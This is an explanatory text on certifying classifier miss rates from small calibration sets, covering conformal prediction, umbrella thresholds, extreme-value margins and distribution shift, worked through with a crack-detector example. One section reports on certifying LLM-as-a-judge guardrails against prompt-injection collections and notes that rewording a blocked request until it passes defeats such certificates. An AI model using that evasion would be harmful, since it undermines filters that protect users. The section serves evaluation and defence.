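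In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested how well a robot arm picked up and placed various objects. They had 60 pairs of real and simulated trials, the same number of pairs the manufacturer could make from its held-out parts, and used confidence intervals that are valid at small sample sizes. When the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72, adding 700 simulations shrank the average 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which saved just over a quarter of the real trials. In another experiment the correlation was −0.05, and simulation saved no real trials. Adding simulations narrows the interval only up to a point, because the uncertainty in the correction for simulator error depends on the 60 pairs.

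### Why rare misses are a hard case

The table assumes that the manufacturer knows the best weight, but in practice the manufacturer has to estimate it from the same few pairs. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated that when the weight is estimated from 60 normally distributed pairs, the combined estimate is less precise than one from the real data alone unless the correlation exceeds 0.13. Using separate halves of the data to choose the weight and compute the estimate raises this threshold to 0.19. Without such a split, the usual confidence intervals are too narrow. In an experiment with 20 labelled protein structures, their coverage was 87%, lower than that of ordinary intervals from the labelled data alone. Badithela and colleagues raise a similar objection to the control-variate intervals of Luo and colleagues, whose coverage fell in one of their tests as they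 added simulations.

Miss rates are harder still, because a good detector misses few cracks. If its true miss rate is 2%, the manufacturer can expect about one miss among its 60 real parts. If the miss rate in simulation is also 2%, a correlation of 0.7 means that the detector misses the simulated twins of about 71% of the real cracks it misses. The manufacturer can't check that with one miss. In Luo and colleagues' driving test, by contrast, every drive yielded a distance, so every pair informed the estimate of the correlation.

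The additional simulated cracks must also have the same mix of alloys, widths and lighting as the real cracks found in use. If the renderer produces too few hairline cracks, the simulated average will be too low, and the 60 pairs do not correct this because they only compare each real crack with its own twin. Badithela and colleagues took their extra simulated objects from an existing library because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models was available. Their guarantee therefore depends on the library resembling the real objects.

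Unlabeled photographs of real parts avoid the simulation gap. A second model predicts which parts are cracked, and the manufacturer carefully inspects a smaller set to correct for the model's errors. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends this method to the true-positive rate, which is one minus the miss rate, and to the false-positive rate. Its guarantee holds only in large samples, and only if the manufacturer chooses parts for inspection at random or with probabilities that depend only on the photograph. The 60 held-out parts do not qualify, because the manufacturer chose them for being cracked. If one part in 1,000 is cracked, the manufacturer would have to inspect about 60,000 parts chosen purely at random to find 60 cracked ones.

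The manufacturer could inspect suspicious-looking parts more often and weight the results accordingly, as long as every part had some chance of inspection. But the cracks that a detector misses are often in parts that look sound. If the manufacturer inspects one in 1,000 of those parts, each missed crack it finds counts as about 1,000, so the estimated miss rate will depend on a few parts.

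## Can the alarm threshold be set so that the miss rate is guaranteed?

The manufacturer can freeze everything in the detector except the threshold, run the 60 held-out cracked parts through it, and use their lowest score as the threshold. With 95% confidence, the resulting detector misses at most 4.9% of cracked parts, however good the network is, but a poor network raises more false alarms. The 60 parts, now used as a calibration set, must still be independent draws from the cracked parts that the claim covers.

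### Where a new crack ranks

Add one new cracked part to the 60. If the 61 parts are independent draws from the same distribution, nothing distinguishes the new one, and each part is equally likely to have the lowest score. The detector misses the new part only if its score lies below all the others, so

$$\Pr(\text{miss})\le\frac{1}{61}\approx1.6\%.$$

This argument doesn't depend on the network or the shape of the score distribution. It requires only that the 61 parts be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, which is a weaker condition than independence. If the manufacturer uses the $k$-th lowest of $n$ scores as the threshold, the detector misses the new part only if it ranks among the lowest $k$ of $n+1$, which happens with probability at most $k/(n+1)$. Tied scores can only lower this probability, because the detector flags a part whose score equals the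 threshold.

Methods that turn ranks into guarantees in this way are called conformal prediction. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* gives a short proof for false alarms that also works for misses if the classes are swapped. It also derives the minimum size of a useful calibration set. A miss-rate limit of $\varepsilon$ requires at least $1/\varepsilon-1$ positives, which is 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%.

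### Two guarantees from the same threshold

The 1.6% and the 4.9% both describe a threshold at the lowest of 60 scores. They differ because the threshold depends on which 60 cracks the manufacturer happened to get. If the sample includes a very faint crack, the threshold is low and the detector misses almost nothing. If all 60 cracks are easy, the threshold is too high. Once the manufacturer has frozen it, the detector has one definite miss rate $\beta$. When scores have no ties, this rate exceeds a value $t$ only if all 60 cracks fall outside the lowest-scoring share $t$ of cracks, so

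$$\Pr(\beta>t)=(1-t)^{60}.$$

The average of this distribution is 1/61. Setting the probability to 5% gives $t=4.9\%$, the Clopper-Pearson bound for no misses in 60. The same relationship holds for higher thresholds:

| Threshold | Calibration cracks missed | Average miss rate | 95% bound | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0 | 1.6% | 4.9% | 4.6% |
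| Second lowest | 1 | 3.3% | 7.7% | 19% |
| Third lowest | 2 | 4.9% | 10.1% | 42% |

A conformal method with a limit of 5% would choose the third row, since 3/61 is just under 5%. Its guarantee is correct, but 42% of manufacturers who used the method would install a detector that misses more than 5% of cracks. Even when the threshold is set at the lowest score, 37% of calibration sets give a detector whose miss rate is above the average of 1.6%.

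A certificate covers one frozen detector, so it needs the 95% bound, which statisticians call calibration-conditional. The average is taken over random draws of both the calibration data and the new part, but the manufacturer calibrates once and then inspects thousands of parts with the same threshold. The average is enough for someone who relies on many separately calibrated detectors and cares only about the total number of misses.

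### The Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm

Neyman-Pearson classification means keeping one error rate below a limit while making the other as low as possible. Gruffaz and colleagues set out the umbrella algorithm that Tong, Feng and Li published for this purpose in 2018. For a limit $\varepsilon$ on the miss rate and a permitted chance $\gamma$ of a false certificate, it works as follows:

1. Train the network without the $n$ calibration positives.
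2. Compute the scores of the calibration positives and sort them.
3. Find the largest rank $k$ for which $F(k-1;n,\varepsilon)\le\gamma$, where $F$ is the binomial sum from the exact bound.
4. Use the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold.

If even the lowest score fails the condition in step 3, no threshold based on ranks can guarantee the limit. The lowest score passes when $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le\gamma$, so a 5% limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence requires at least 59 positives. With 60, the manufacturer must use the lowest score for a limit of 5% and may use the second lowest for a limit of 10%. It has to derive the rank from the limit and the sample size, because looking at the scores first and picking a convenient gap would invalidate the 95% confidence.

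The minimum of 59 positives is the same as for testing a fixed threshold, but the risk to the manufacturer is different. A fixed detector with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of catching all 60 cracks in a test. The umbrella algorithm always produces a threshold once there are 59 positives, but the uncertainty results in false alarms.

For example, suppose that the scores of sound parts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that those of cracked parts follow the same distribution shifted up by 4. A manufacturer who knew these distributions could set the threshold for a miss rate of exactly 5% and would get false alarms on 0.9% of sound parts. With 60 cracked parts for calibration, the typical false-alarm rate is 4.2%. With 600 it would be about 1.4%, because the threshold would no longer have to depend on the single lowest score among them. When the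 threshold does depend on that score, one sound part mislabelled "cracked" can pull it down into the range of sound parts.

### False certificates among those granted

The 95% confidence applies across all the calibrations the manufacturer might have carried out. Discarding those that give too many false alarms leaves a biased sample, because a high threshold causes both few false alarms and many misses. If the buyer in the example accepts at most 1% false alarms, only about 5.5% of calibration sets give a high enough threshold, and in 83% of those the true miss rate exceeds 5%.

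Haroon and Fleming (2026) measured this effect in *Certified Safety Curation*. Their procedure selects recorded robot runs as training data, then either certifies that at most 25% of the selected runs are unsafe or refuses to issue a certificate. They repeated the calibration 2,000 times for each combination of task, random seed and sample size. In every combination, at most 7.8% of attempts produced a false certificate, below the permitted 10%. On one task, however, fewer than 1% of attempts produced a certificate, and all of those certificates were false.

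The share of certificates that are false is at most the permitted failure level divided by the share of attempts that succeed. An issuer that permits 5% and certifies half of all attempts can therefore expect up to 10% of its certificates to be false. The bound is weak when few attempts succeed, so an issuer should publish the share that do.

### Other losses and several settings

A miss is an all-or-nothing loss. A manufacturer may care instead about the share of a crack's length that the detector fails to mark, which lies between 0 and 1 for each part. Conformal risk control, a method published in 2024, extends the ranking argument to such losses, provided that raising the threshold never reduces them. It uses the highest threshold at which

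$$\frac{\text{sum of the losses on the }n\text{ calibration parts}+1}{n+1}\le\varepsilon.$$

The added 1 stands for the worst possible loss on the new part. For ordinary misses with 60 parts and a limit of 5%, the formula allows two misses, which again sets the threshold at the third-lowest score. The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets.

Risk-controlling prediction sets, from 2021, give the calibration-conditional version. The manufacturer starts at the lowest threshold and moves up, computing an upper confidence bound on the expected loss at each one, and keeps the last threshold before the bound first exceeds the limit. Trying many thresholds requires no Bonferroni correction, because the procedure can choose an unsafe threshold only if the bound is too low at the point where the true loss reaches the limit, which happens at most 5% of the time. For misses, the exact binomial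 bound gives the same threshold as the umbrella algorithm.

Both methods adjust one setting that moves the loss in only one direction. Learn-then-Test drops this condition. The manufacturer lists candidate configurations in advance, and these may differ in network, cropping and threshold at once. For each candidate, it tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds the limit, usually with a Bonferroni correction. It may then install whichever candidate raises the fewest false alarms among those for which the hypothesis was rejected.

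| Method | What it adjusts | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold | One threshold | Miss rate within the limit on average over calibration sets |
| Conformal risk control | One threshold, for any loss that never falls as it rises | Expected loss within the limit on average over calibration sets |
| Umbrella algorithm | One threshold | With 95% confidence, this detector's miss rate is within the limit |
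| Risk-controlling prediction sets | One threshold, for any loss that never falls as it rises | With 95% confidence, this detector's expected loss is within the limit |
| Learn-then-Test | A list of candidates fixed in advance | With 95% confidence, every accepted candidate is within the limit |

### Warnings for drivers

In an early safety application from robotics, *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) calibrated a system that warns drivers when another vehicle is about to come too close. An existing model predicts where the surrounding vehicles will go, and the system warns the driver if the predicted distance falls below a threshold. Past situations that became dangerous determine the threshold, and most of the experiments used only about 50 of them.

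On nuScenes, a set of real driving recordings, the share of dangerous situations without a warning stayed below the theoretical limit with a 5% target. The tests also covered a second driving dataset and a robot that grasps objects, and the false alarm rate was below 1% in many of the set-ups. The guarantee would also hold for a bad prediction model, but the driver would get more needless warnings.

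The guarantee applies to the average miss rate. Luo and colleagues argue that this is enough for an individual driver, who will rarely meet more than one such danger, but that it may reassure the owner of a large fleet less, because failures can be correlated. They found little correlation in their driving data. Even if dangerous situations are independent, every car in a fleet uses the same threshold, and the miss rate at that threshold may be above the average. With 30 calibration examples, the average miss rate at the lowest-score threshold is at most 3.2%, but the 95% bound for the installed system is 9.5%.

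Luo and colleagues also overstate how much the average guarantee reduces the amount of data needed. They compare its requirement, which grows as $1/\varepsilon$, with a requirement for a high-confidence guarantee that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The second requirement comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that ignores the low variance of rare events. For a limit of 5% at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 600 dangerous examples, whereas the exact binomial bound requires 59. The average guarantee requires 19, so the actual reduction is about a factor of three.

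### Silencing alarms in intensive care

Monitors in intensive care raise so many false alarms that staff can't attend to them all. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, used Learn-then-Test to decide which alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, software could silence. Experts had reviewed the 5,037 alarms in their data and found 71% of them false. The software keeps each alarm, silences it or refers it for review.

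The certificate limits the share of real alarms among those silenced, not the miss rate, which is the share of real alarms that are silenced. With a limit of 5%, 95% confidence and 1,661 calibration alarms, the simpler of two versions chose among 59 thresholds. On a test set of 482 alarms, 137 of them real, it silenced an average of 74.8% of the false alarms over three training runs, along with two, three and one of the real alarms in the individual runs. If the alarms were independent, three misses in 137 would give a 95% upper bound of about 5.6% on the miss rate.

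The certified share, which is the share of silenced alarms that are real, can differ greatly from the miss rate, which is the share of real alarms that are silenced. In a larger set of experiments, a version certified at a limit of 10% silenced 10,138 alarms, of which 690 were real. Those 690 were 6.8% of the silenced alarms, which is within the limit, but 16% of all real alarms. The certified share also depends on how common false alarms are, so a hospital with fewer of them could not rely on the certified limit.

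Learn-then-Test reduced the number of alarms the software could silence. In 15 training runs with a 5% risk limit, choosing the highest threshold whose observed risk met the limit silenced 82.8% of false alarms, but the risk on fresh alarms exceeded 5% in ten runs. Learn-then-Test silenced 57.3%. It accepted a threshold in 14 runs, and the risk on fresh alarms stayed within 5% in all 14.

Longer lists of candidates made certification harder. Syed and Yasaei first combined the 59 thresholds with 15 levels of a second score for signal quality, which gave 885 candidates. When they chose a candidate on one part of the data and certified it on another, this list produced a certificate in one of 15 runs, and a list of 30 candidates did so in seven. Choosing the list itself on the first part raised that to eight runs, but they devised this rule after seeing the long list fail. They estimate that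 certifying 5% in every run would take about 4,000 calibration alarms with the long list and about 2,000 with the list of 59.

These figures assume independent alarms, but the 5,037 alarms come from 2,260 recordings. An approximate check that resampled whole recordings changed none of the decisions. The release contains no patient identifiers, so Syed and Yasaei could not count by patient.

### Guardrails without a score

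Some classifiers return only a verdict, so they have no threshold to adjust. For example, a developer can build a guardrail, a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs of a language model, by instructing another language model to answer "block" or "allow". The developer then has to choose among instructions instead of thresholds. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* certifies with 90% confidence that the share of attacks missed under the chosen instructions stays within a set limit, for limits of 10%, 20% and 30%.

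One of its two procedures generates 20 candidate instructions from training data and applies Learn-then-Test. The other rewrites instructions in response to earlier certification results, which are available only through a restricted interface similar to the reusable holdout. The paper tests both procedures on two collections of prompt injections (texts that try to override a model's instructions), with two language models as judges. The larger collection, BIPIA, provided 903 attacks for certification, and the smaller, Deepset, provided 149.

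With the fixed list, four of the twelve combinations of collection, judge and limit ended without a certificate. The arithmetic explains part of this. With 149 attacks, 20 candidates and a limit of 10%, an instruction may miss at most five attacks, or 3.4%. The adaptive procedure found a certifiable instruction every time, but strict limits blocked many harmless inputs:

| Limit on missed attacks | Harmless inputs blocked, BIPIA | Harmless inputs blocked, Deepset |
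|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% and 22% | 17% and 6% |
| 20% | 14% and 15% | 5% and 1% |
| 30% | 14% and 11% | 4% and 0% |

The first figure in each cell is for the older judge, GPT-4o mini, and the second is for GPT-5.4 mini. In every certified case, the miss rate on separate test data stayed within the limit. In 50 repetitions on BIPIA with a 20% limit, the procedure produced a certificate in 49. The miss rates on test data in those 49 were all within the limit and averaged 9%, so the certificates were quite conservative. They apply to attacks drawn at random from the same source and do not cover an attacker who rewords a blocked request until one version gets through.

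### Limits below one miss in N

Suppose the manufacturer needs a miss rate of at most 0.1% and still has 60 calibration cracks. Apart from flagging everything, the safest threshold that can be chosen by rank is the lowest of the 60 crack scores. The probability that this threshold meets the limit is only $1-0.999^{60}$, or 5.8%, while a certificate requires 95%.

Accepting a guarantee that holds only on average hardly helps. Luo and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only the order of the scores and guarantees a miss rate of $\varepsilon$ for every distribution has a false-positive rate of at least $1-(n+1)\varepsilon$. With $n=60$ cracks and a limit of 0.1%, it would have to flag at least 93.9% of sound parts. The best it could do is raise the alarm at random most of the time and otherwise apply the lowest-score threshold.

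Ranks show how often a new crack will score below the lowest one so far, but not how far below. To set a threshold below that lowest score, the manufacturer has to use the distances between scores and assume something about cracks that score lower than any it has seen.

### Thresholds from extreme-value theory

Gruffaz and colleagues take this assumption from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate, for instance, the height of a flood that nobody has yet recorded. They work with the largest values, and reversing the sign of the scores makes the lowest crack scores the largest. Let $D$ be the distance by which a crack's score falls below some low reference score. For many distributions, once the reference is low enough,

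$$\Pr(D>y)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape of the tail. If $\xi$ is negative, the tail ends, and no crack can score below a certain point. At $\xi=0$ the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, an exponential tail. A positive $\xi$ means a heavy tail, which Gruffaz and colleagues exclude because the safety margin would be so wide that the detector might clear hardly any negatives. For a single score, their method then has four steps:

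1. Check with a permutation test whether some negatives lie significantly beyond the most extreme positive. If not, flag everything.
2. Take the $K$ most extreme positives, with $K$ close to the square root of their number.
3. Test whether the tail is exponential or has an end.
4. If it has an end, estimate where and put the threshold there. If it is exponential, compute the average distance $\hat m$ of the $K$ scores from the next one, and move the threshold beyond the most extreme positive by the margin $\Delta=-\hat m\ln(1-Q)$.

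The value $Q$ controls how cautious the threshold is, and a rule of thumb sets it to $1-1/(K\ln K)$. For 60 cracks and $K=8$, $Q$ is 0.94 and the margin is $2.8\,\hat m$. If the eight lowest scores are on average 0.4 below the ninth, $\hat m$ is 0.4 and the threshold moves to 1.1 below the lowest score.

If the tail is exactly exponential and $\hat m$ is exactly right, this margin divides the miss rate by about 17, reducing the average from 1.6% to 0.1%. But $\hat m$ is estimated from only eight distances. With the estimation error included, the average miss rate is about 0.24%, and the miss rate exceeds about 1% in one calibration set out of 20. For an exponential tail, the method therefore lowers the 95% confidence bound from 4.9% to about 1%, which is still ten times the required 0.1%.

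The result also depends on the shape of the tail. The next table applies the exponential margin to three distributions, using typical values for 60 cracks and leaving out sampling error:

| Tail of the crack scores | Miss rate at the most extreme score | Miss rate after the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| Exponential | 1.6% | 0.10% |
| Log-normal | 1.6% | 0.29% |

The log-normal distribution (here with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale) approaches its limiting shape so slowly that the formula fits poorly at any realistic sample size. Gruffaz and colleagues acknowledge that the log-normal violates the assumptions of their theorem, and call their analysis an optimistic scenario. Their simulations used exponential and nearly exponential tails, and a uniform distribution, so they did not test this kind of failure. The manufacturer's eight scores are also too few to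 reliably distinguish an exponential tail from a log-normal one.

The results on real data are mixed. Gruffaz and colleagues used four datasets, covering card fraud, corruption among Brazilian officials, and two kinds of cancer screening. They repeated five-fold cross-validation ten times. One version of the method sets limits on each input feature separately and clears a case if any feature lies outside them. The table compares this version, at $Q=0.9$, with the plain rule that uses the range of the training positives without a margin. The numbers are averages per fold:

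| Dataset | Positives missed, plain range | Positives missed, with margin | Negatives cleared, plain range | Negatives cleared, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 6.7 | 0.6 | 43,402 | 5,226 |
| Corruption | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1,744 | 940 |
| Cervical screening | 0.2 | 0.3 | 12.6 | 8.7 |
| Unnamed cancer screening | 1.6 | 0.4 | 12.6 | 9.2 |

The method greatly reduced misses on three datasets. On cervical screening, the plain range cleared more negatives per missed positive than any other method compared. False alarms were very common. With the margin, the classifier flagged about 91% of honest card payments and 98% of officials with no record of corruption.

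It also did not always reach the miss rate it was designed for, about one in $N$. The fraud classifier was trained on roughly 394 frauds, which makes one in $N$ about 0.25%, but it missed about 0.6% of frauds. One likely reason is that every feature adds its own chance of a miss, which Gruffaz and colleagues chose not to correct for.

The manufacturer can still lower the threshold by the margin without relying on the tail assumption for its certificate. Lowering the threshold cannot increase misses, so the 4.9% bound from the ranks remains valid. To certify a lower figure, the manufacturer would have to list the shape of the tail among the certificate's assumptions.

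## What if deployment mixes the tested conditions in other proportions?

The bounds so far apply to cracked parts mixed in the same proportions as the test or calibration data, but in the running example the proportions in deployment are different. Of the 60 held-out cracked parts, 50 are alloy A and 10 are alloy B. In deployment, two-thirds of the cracked parts made of these two alloys are alloy A and one-third are alloy B. Alloy C has no test images and needs other methods, so the bounds below cover only alloys A and B.

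### Covariate, label and conditional shift

Researchers distinguish three kinds of distribution shift by what stays the same:

- **Covariate shift:** the mix of inputs changes, but a given input has the same probability of being positive. For example, customers order more parts in alloy B. The camera sees more alloy B, but a photograph that would have shown a crack before still shows one.
- **Label shift:** prevalence changes, but the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. For example, a worn press doubles the number of cracks of every kind.
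- **Conditional shift:** the same input has a different probability of being positive. For example, a buyer starts to count short surface lines as cracks, so some photographs change class without looking any different.

The last kind can raise the miss rate substantially even if no image changes. Suppose the detector misses 2% of the old cracks and 60% of the short lines, and there is one short line for every four old cracks. Its overall miss rate rises from 2% to 13.6%.

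### When cracks become rarer

The miss rate depends only on the photographs of cracked parts, so pure label shift leaves it unchanged. Precision does change. With prevalence $\pi$, miss rate $\beta$ and false-positive rate $\alpha$,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi(1-\beta)}{\pi(1-\beta)+(1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

For a detector with a miss rate of 2% and a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Prevalence | Miss rate | Precision | Cracked parts passed per 100,000 inspected |
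|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 92% | 200 |
| 2% | 2% | 67% | 40 |
| 0.2% | 2% | 16% | 4 |

A manufacturer that does not know the new prevalence can estimate it without labelling anything. The share of parts that the detector flags is $\varphi=\pi(1-\beta)+(1-\pi)\alpha$, which gives

$$\pi=\frac{\varphi-\alpha}{1-\beta-\alpha}.$$

If the detector flags 1.2% of parts in a new factory, the prevalence there is about 0.2%. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) develops this method for any number of classes. The method works even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, as long as the confusion table is invertible. With two classes, this means the detector must flag cracked and sound parts at different rates. For rare classes, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. If that rate were 1.1% instead of 1%,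 the estimated prevalence would halve to 0.1%.

Lipton and colleagues had medical diagnosis in mind, where a disease causes the symptoms. A disease can become rarer without its symptoms changing, but cracks often change in both number and kind. Suppose 80% of cracks are wide and the rest are hairline, and the detector misses 1% of the wide cracks and 6% of the hairline ones. Its overall miss rate is 2%. A better casting process then prevents 90% of wide cracks but no hairline cracks. The share of parts that are cracked falls from 2% to 0.56%, and the miss rate rises to 4.6%. Fewer cracked parts get through (26 per 100,000 parts instead of 40), but a certificate stating that the miss rate is at most 4% is now false.

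### Weighting the test results

If the manufacturer knows how the mix has changed, it can correct the estimate by giving some test results more weight. Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of cracked parts in the test data and $q(x)$ their distribution in use, and let $m(x)$ be 1 if the detector misses part $x$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\beta=\sum_x q(x)\,m(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,m(x).$$

The miss rate in use is therefore the average of $w(x)\,m(x)$ over the test distribution, with importance weights $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$. Alloy A makes up 5/6 of the test parts and 2/3 of those in use, so its weight is 0.8. Alloy B makes up 1/6 of the test parts and 1/3 of those in use, so its weight is 2.0. The weighted estimate divides the total weight of the missed parts by the total weight of all parts. One missed alloy B part adds 3.3 percentage points to this estimate, and one missed alloy A part adds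 1.3.

According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), this identity holds when every kind of input that occurs in use can also occur in the test data, and a given input has the same class probabilities in both. If the weights are based only on the alloy, the cracks within each alloy must also have the same mix of widths and positions in the test data as in use.

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. If the detector's miss rate is the same for both alloys, the variance of the weighted estimate is

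$$\frac{\beta(1-\beta)}{n_{\text{eff}}},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{(50\times0.8+10\times2)^2}{50\times0.8^2+10\times2^2}=\frac{3600}{72}=50.$$

This is the effective sample size for weighted data. Putting 50 parts and no misses into the exact formula gives a bound of 5.8%, so testing the wrong mix seems to raise the bound only modestly.

The 5.8% is not a valid 95% bound. It assumes that the detector misses cracks equally often in both alloys, but then the mix would not matter and the manufacturer could have used all 60 parts without weights. If all the misses occur on alloy B, the 60 parts provide only as much evidence as about 30 parts drawn in the deployment mix. If they all occur on alloy A, the figure is about 75. A test without misses cannot show which is the case. For example, a detector that finds every crack in alloy A but misses 18%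 of those in alloy B has a miss rate of 6% in use. It still has a 14% chance of finding all ten alloy B cracks in the test and receiving the false bound of 5.8%, whereas a valid 95% bound would be wrong at most 5% of the time.

### Bounds that allow for different miss rates

A safer method combines the separate 97.5% bounds for the two alloys, which are 7.1% for alloy A and 30.8% for alloy B if the test has no misses:

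$$\tfrac23\times7.1\%+\tfrac13\times30.8\%\approx15\%.$$

This holds whatever the two miss rates are, but it is pessimistic, because it assumes that the manufacturer was as lucky as possible with both alloys at once. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, treat the conditions jointly. Their method, developed for nuclear protection systems, finds the highest miss rate in use among all pairs $(\beta_A,\beta_B)$ that would have produced a clean test at least 5% of the time:

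$$\text{maximise }\ \tfrac23\beta_A+\tfrac13\beta_B\quad\text{subject to}\quad(1-\beta_A)^{50}(1-\beta_B)^{10}\ge0.05.$$

The worst pair of miss rates is 0% in alloy A and 25.9% in alloy B, which gives a bound of 8.6%. The method covers only tests without failures, so the manufacturer has to decide in advance to claim nothing if the detector misses a crack.

A simpler option is to discard 30 of the alloy A results at random. The remaining 20 alloy A and 10 alloy B parts have the right proportions, and 30 parts without a miss give a bound of 9.5%.

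| Method, with no misses in 60 parts | Bound | Valid if the alloys have different miss rates? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the change in mix | 4.9% | No |
| Use the effective sample size of 50 | 5.8% | No |
| Joint worst case | 8.6% | Yes |
| Discard 30 alloy A results | 9.5% | Yes |
| Combine separate bounds | 15.0% | Yes |

The joint method also shows which extra tests are worth running. Ten more alloy B cracks without a miss would lower the bound from 8.6% to 4.6%, but ten more alloy A cracks would not lower it. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 clean tests, six of them in the rarest class. If that class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands, the bound rises from 0.1% to 4.0%. With 300 more clean tests of that class, the bound after the same change would be 0.22%.

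### Weighted thresholds

Weights can also correct a threshold set by conformal prediction. Without a shift, each of 61 cracked parts is equally likely to be the new one. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed that under covariate shift, a part's probability of being the new one is proportional to its weight. To keep the average miss rate within $\varepsilon$, the manufacturer uses the highest threshold for which

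$$\frac{\text{total weight of the calibration cracks missed}+w_{\text{new}}}{\text{total weight of all calibration cracks}+w_{\text{new}}}\le\varepsilon.$$

At a limit of 5%, equal weights allow two misses, as before. With the alloy weights, the threshold for a new alloy B part allows one missed alloy A crack and no missed alloy B cracks. The threshold for a new alloy A part allows two missed alloy A cracks or one missed alloy B crack. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same kind of weights for label shift. Under label shift, every cracked part has the same weight, so the threshold for missed cracks does not change.

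Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of aerofoils, using intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Over 5,000 random splits, the intervals contained it an average of 90.2% of the time without a shift, 82.2% with one, and 90.8% with a shift after weighting. Weighting made the results vary more from split to split, by about as much as expected from the effective sample size. Each split had several hundred calibration cases, and one in ten values fell outside its interval, so this success does not carry over to a test of 60 cracks with no misses.

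This guarantee again holds only on average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) compares two ways to get the 95% guarantee that a certificate needs. The first, by Park and colleagues, keeps each calibration case with a probability proportional to its weight and applies the Clopper-Pearson bound to the cases it keeps. For the two alloys, this means keeping every alloy B crack and 40% of the alloy A cracks. A limit of 5% requires 59 cracks after this selection, or about 118 before it.

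Pournaderi's own method keeps all the cases and makes the weighted threshold more cautious by a calculated margin. With these alloy weights and a 5% limit, its main formula gives no usable threshold with fewer than about 250 cracks. It does better when large weights apply to only a few cases. In one of Pournaderi's examples, a group makes up 0.05% of the calibration data but 1% of cases in use. Park and colleagues' method would discard about 95% of the calibration data because of that group.

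### When the weights are estimates

The manufacturer may not know the mix in use. If it has unlabelled photographs from the new factory, it can train a second classifier to distinguish them from the calibration photographs. When that classifier gives a photograph a probability $\hat p$ of coming from the new factory, its weight is proportional to $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$. In the aerofoil test, weights estimated this way did as well as the exact ones, with an average of 91.0%. One of the two classifiers sometimes returned a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped its probabilities at 0.99.

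Errors in the weights can invalidate the guarantee. Pournaderi proves that these errors raise the miss rate by at most half their average absolute size. For two alloys, this bound equals the error in alloy B's share of the cracked parts. If that share is 38% instead of 33%, the miss rate could be almost five percentage points higher than calculated, but only if the detector misses nearly every alloy B crack and no alloy A cracks. Errors unrelated to the detector's scores don't invalidate the guarantee.

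Using a range is safer. If alloy B's share is between 25% and 45%, the joint method gives a bound of 11.7% at the worst end. This needs no further correction because the method's limits on the two miss rates do not depend on the mix. Pournaderi's similar method for thresholds uses a lower and an upper limit for each weight.

Much of the remaining theory concerns large samples. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that the weighted estimate improves at the usual square-root rate only if the average squared weight is finite. That average is always finite with two alloys, but it may not be with a continuous feature such as crack width. The paper also shows that a bootstrap is valid only if it re-estimates the weights for every resample. The bootstrap does not help the manufacturer, because every resample of a test without misses also has no misses.

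When estimated weights fail to correct a shift, the cause is hard to identify. Afrin and Shihab list four possible causes: a conditional shift, inputs that the old data do not cover, badly estimated weights, or too little data. They studied language models that judge whether answers are correct and give a probability. Refitting those probabilities with just 16 labelled examples from the new domain did harm in 9% of cases, while a correction fitted on the old domain did harm in 34%.

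### A test on intent routing

Priye and colleagues tested corrections for two kinds of shift on a system that sorts requests to a digital assistant by intent. The system acts only on predictions that look reliable, and at least 90% of those should be right. About 6% of the requests in the original data were out of scope, meaning that they matched none of the known intents.

When the share of out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, the precision of the old thresholds fell to 75.3%. Correcting with the exact proportions raised precision to 93.5%, but the system acted on only 45.5% of requests. With estimated weights, the system acted on 68.7% of requests, but precision was 86.7%, below the target. The exact correction worked because only the proportions had changed.

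To create a conditional shift, Priye and colleagues turned some of the confident correct answers into errors and left the requests unchanged. Because the inputs stay the same, every weight based on them is 1, and reweighting has no effect. With 5% of those answers changed, recalibrating with fresh labels brought precision to 91.3%, and the system acted on about half of the requests. With 10% changed, no run produced a certificate. Monitoring was too slow to replace recalibration. A monitor that labelled 5% of traffic detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

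### What unlabelled images cannot show

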